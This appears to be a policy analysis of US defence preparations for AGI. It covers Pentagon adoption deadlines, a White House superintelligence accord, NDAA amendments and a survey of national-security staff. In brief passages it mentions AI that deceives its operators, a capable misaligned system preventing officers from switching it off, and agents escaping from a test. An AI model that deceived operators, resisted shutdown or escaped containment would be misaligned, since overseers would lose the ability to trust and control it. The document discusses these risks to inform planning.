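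The Pentagon has backed its adoption policy with staff and software. It set up the GenAI.mil Task Force to speed up the use of AI, and the team has been streamlining work for units such as the 82nd Airborne Division, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that staff across the department are also to get access to frontier models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

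President Trump set further deadlines on 5 June in a memorandum on AI in national security. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and 120 days to change its purchasing so it can bring in the most advanced models quickly. The table compares these deadlines with the ones Congress set in the fiscal 2026 act.

| Task | Who set it | Time allowed |
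|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the policy on autonomous weapons | President | 90 days |
| Review purchasing so that new models arrive quickly | President | 120 days |
| Report on AGI and other advanced AI | Congress | About 13 months |
| Finish a common framework for assessing AI models | Congress | About 17 months |
| Assess the major AI systems in use | Congress | About 2 years |

Some of the difference is reasonable, since a good method for assessing AI takes longer to develop than a purchasing rule. But companies release new frontier models many times a year, so the Pentagon could buy and replace several generations of models before it has to finish assessing any of them.

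The assessments may also miss the systems that matter most in a short-timeline scenario. A system must have at least 500 users a year to count as "major", and the definition excludes systems that the Pentagon uses only for research or testing. In *AI 2027*, the most capable models spend months inside one company before the public sees them. A comparable military model with 300 users would not count as major. Basumallik and colleagues think Congress should ask how the Pentagon plans to assess such systems.

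One could defend the rapid adoption in the January strategy as a response to short timelines. If AI is about to change warfare, an armed force that has used it for two years will adapt better than one that is still writing a policy. This is a good argument for training staff and trying out tools, but it does not apply to the theft of model weights, a rival's sudden lead or an AI that deceives its operators.

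### The White House accord and task force

On 29 September 2026, the US president issued an executive order and signed a voluntary agreement with the AI industry, the Accord on Super Intelligence. He then set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord with six leading developers. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry form its own body to set safety and security standards.

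*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the task force has no statutory authority. It can publicise a company's broken promise or threaten the company with other laws, but a company that leaves the accord breaks no rule.

Emil Michael, one of the task force's four leaders, runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, a post that by law carries a seat on the AI Futures Steering Committee. So the two groups could easily share information. For instance, if the task force learns that a model has started to automate a company's research, the committee's members would be among those who need to know.

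Events probably did more than scenarios to bring about the accord. *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded action on AI security after the break-in at Hugging Face, and the accord followed. An incident can persuade politicians much faster than a forecast. But a government that waits for incidents will learn mainly about dangers that cause smaller incidents first, and a stolen model might do serious harm without that warning.

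The new vocabulary makes the government's intentions harder to read. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the executive order told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind, although some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November, but the office's mission and existing programmes did not change, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). A foreign analyst who finds "super intelligence" in an American budget document may therefore be reading about a contract for office chatbots. If the analyst's government mistakes it for a crash programme, that could contribute to the race that critics of these scenarios fear.

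### Proposals for the 2027 defence act

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan proposed a much more detailed mandate. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have created an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The initiative would run classified and unclassified wargames on AGI, write response plans for the crises they simulated, and list the legal powers, staff and relationships that the department lacked. The chief AI officer would then have a year to plan how to include the findings in the military's contingency plans.

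Of the American proposals described here, Harrigan's comes closest to linking a scenario to an order. Section 1535 calls for senior officials to think about AGI, while Harrigan's text sets out what should happen after an exercise. Harrigan's proposal also addresses some of the committee's weaknesses. It defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, and would have had the Pentagon describe several tiers of AGI by their capabilities. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level education or similar experience in AI or a related field, and they could spend 90 days or more working at AI companies.

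The amendment also called for the Pentagon to assess whether it should build AGI itself, in a central and highly secure project. Studying the option does not commit the United States to a race, but a Chinese official who read the amendment might still worry about one.

Harrigan wanted his text in the research part of the act. That part of the version dated 8 December 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has no section on AGI, though Congress sometimes moves a proposal elsewhere or keeps only parts of it. The research part includes a framework for assessing future quantum computers. Nobody knows when those will become useful either, so uncertainty about dates can't be the only reason to leave AGI out.

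The committees that drafted the act focused on AI that the armed forces already use or will soon have. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted a department-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed", security standards for them, and a study of whether soldiers lose essential skills when they rely on AI. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models quickly.

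Some of these measures would still be useful in a short-timeline scenario. The Senate committee's rules for autonomous weapons require a way for human operators to intervene, a manual fallback and a central record of failures and near misses. They also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Officers who can switch off a faulty drone are better prepared to stop a misaligned one, although a much more capable AI might prevent them from doing so.

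### What security professionals expect

Few surveys have asked national security staff when they expect AGI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, asked 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

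The median respondent expected AGI in 2032, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty respondents thought the step from AGI to superintelligence would never happen. The median gap between the two was about five years. (This need not equal the six years between the two medians, because each respondent has a different gap.)

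These officials and experts disagree sharply with *AI 2027* about the speed of takeoff. *AI 2027* allows nine months from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. If the officials and experts are right, armed forces will have several years in which AI is about as able as people, which would be long enough to complete some of the programmes that would come too late in the scenario. The Ottawa workshop skipped this period.

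The sample does not represent the whole profession. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through their own networks and referrals, and about a third of the 350 they invited completed the survey. More than half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, so an infantry general might answer quite differently. The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. People already interested in AI risk were probably more likely to respond.

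However, the survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and months before METR published its findings about Anthropic, so some respondents might now give earlier dates.

Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. This is another reason to begin the slowest measures without waiting for a trigger.

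Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report that no institution has a mechanism for acting on a sign that people are losing control of AI. This comes from optional written answers, where what they call a "smaller but insistent group" raised loss of control, so it is best read as informed testimony from some insiders. A structured question gave firmer evidence of a related problem. When asked what was missing from the defence against AI threats, 59% of respondents chose speed of response, more than chose laws or coordination with companies.

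The survey's median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, yet most respondents put the chance that AI would kill more than ten million people before 2050 at under 10%. Either they think a loss of control would usually be survivable, or many had something modest in mind, such as an agent escaping from a test, as agents did within weeks of the survey's end. A planner would need to know what respondents meant before using the 33% figure.

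The foreword states that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave a concrete answer to both questions, which is about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. Nine of them chose the same range for both answers. The result shows that many of those willing to put a number on the risk think it is too high, but not that most of the profession does.

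### The case for setting AGI scenarios aside

Some of the professionals in the survey rejected AGI as a basis for policy. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy." Another argued that the armed forces can improve their capabilities without judging how likely AGI is.

Their objection is strong. A defence ministry needs protection against specific abilities, such as breaking into its networks or helping somebody make a pathogen, rather than against intelligence in general. AI systems may gain these abilities years apart, so an official who waits for a single moment called AGI could miss all of them. Harrigan's tiers are one way to accept this objection and still plan, because each tier would describe what the AI can do.

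But a list of separate abilities can leave out what makes short timelines different, which is that AI may speed up its own development. If it does, many abilities may improve together and faster than before, so someone has to monitor AI research itself. Banks asks about "rapid capability amplification", which covers this without relying on any definition of AGI.

Other respondents distrusted the companies that sell AI. One claimed that companies would keep manipulating the definitions of AGI and superintelligence "to create hype for investment". Several linked this to a shortage of technical staff in government, which leaves officials relying on what suppliers tell them and lets suppliers shape policy.

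It is reasonable to suspect companies' statements, but a planner can't assume that they all err in the same direction. A firm that wants investors may exaggerate what its models can do, while one that wants to avoid regulation may play it down. Anthropic's public report in August 2026 was more reassuring than the private version about how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. The most prominent short-timeline forecasters are also asking for a pause, so their forecasts would be poor marketing for most suppliers. The best remedy is for governments to test models themselves, which many sceptics in the survey also asked for.

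A third objection is that the military AI already in use makes mistakes, which deserve attention first. One respondent complained that AI companies promise everything while their models "fail drastically" in national security work. Others thought that the way these models work inevitably produces false statements, and that staff must therefore check every important answer. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust safeguards on the systems the Pentagon is developing.

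The Pentagon's budget proposal strengthens this objection. Liang reports that the department proposed cutting its operational testing office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee wanted that office to check whether autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. A faulty targeting system could kill the wrong people this year, whether or not AGI is ever developed.

The AI Futures Steering Committee, however, has no money of its own, so abolishing it would not pay for any testers. Better testing, incident reports and a reliable way to override AI help against both current errors and future misaligned systems. Current problems and future scenarios do compete for senior officials' attention, and the sceptics have a point there. A deputy secretary who has one hour for AI should probably spend it on a weapon about to enter service rather than on a scenario for 2030. That is a reason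 to give the scenario to a small permanent staff, which Section 1535 failed to provide.

These objections are of little help in planning measures that take years. Officials can fix a faulty tool after a small enough failure, but a secure data centre has to be ready before anyone tries to steal from it.

### Allies, China and secret planning

The public record is mostly American because Congress gives the Pentagon instructions in published laws. Other governments can give their armed forces the same instructions without publishing them, so the number of documented cases in each country partly depends on how much its government publishes.

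Evidence from Britain includes the Government Office for Science's scenarios and the NCSC's advice on AI hacking. Both bodies are civilian, and their work doesn't show what the Ministry of Defence has planned. The European Union's main AI law exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it isn't a useful source on European defence planning for AGI.

China is the hardest case to assess. Senator Banks, who follows the subject, asked in his letter who shapes the debate about AI's future in China, how its leaders see AGI, and whether they are aiming for AI that improves itself. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of Chinese military procurement documents that found sustained interest in detecting American naval and space assets. Such documents show what the armed forces want to buy, but an office that studied superintelligence might never appear in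 them, because it would need only analysts and a few meetings.

The same caution applies to the United States. The steering committee may attach a classified annex to its report, and the response plans that Harrigan wanted would probably be secret if they existed. An intelligence agency that had found a way to detect a Chinese takeoff would have good reason to keep it secret. An allied planner who needs to know should ask through official channels and meanwhile plan as if no one else has done such work.
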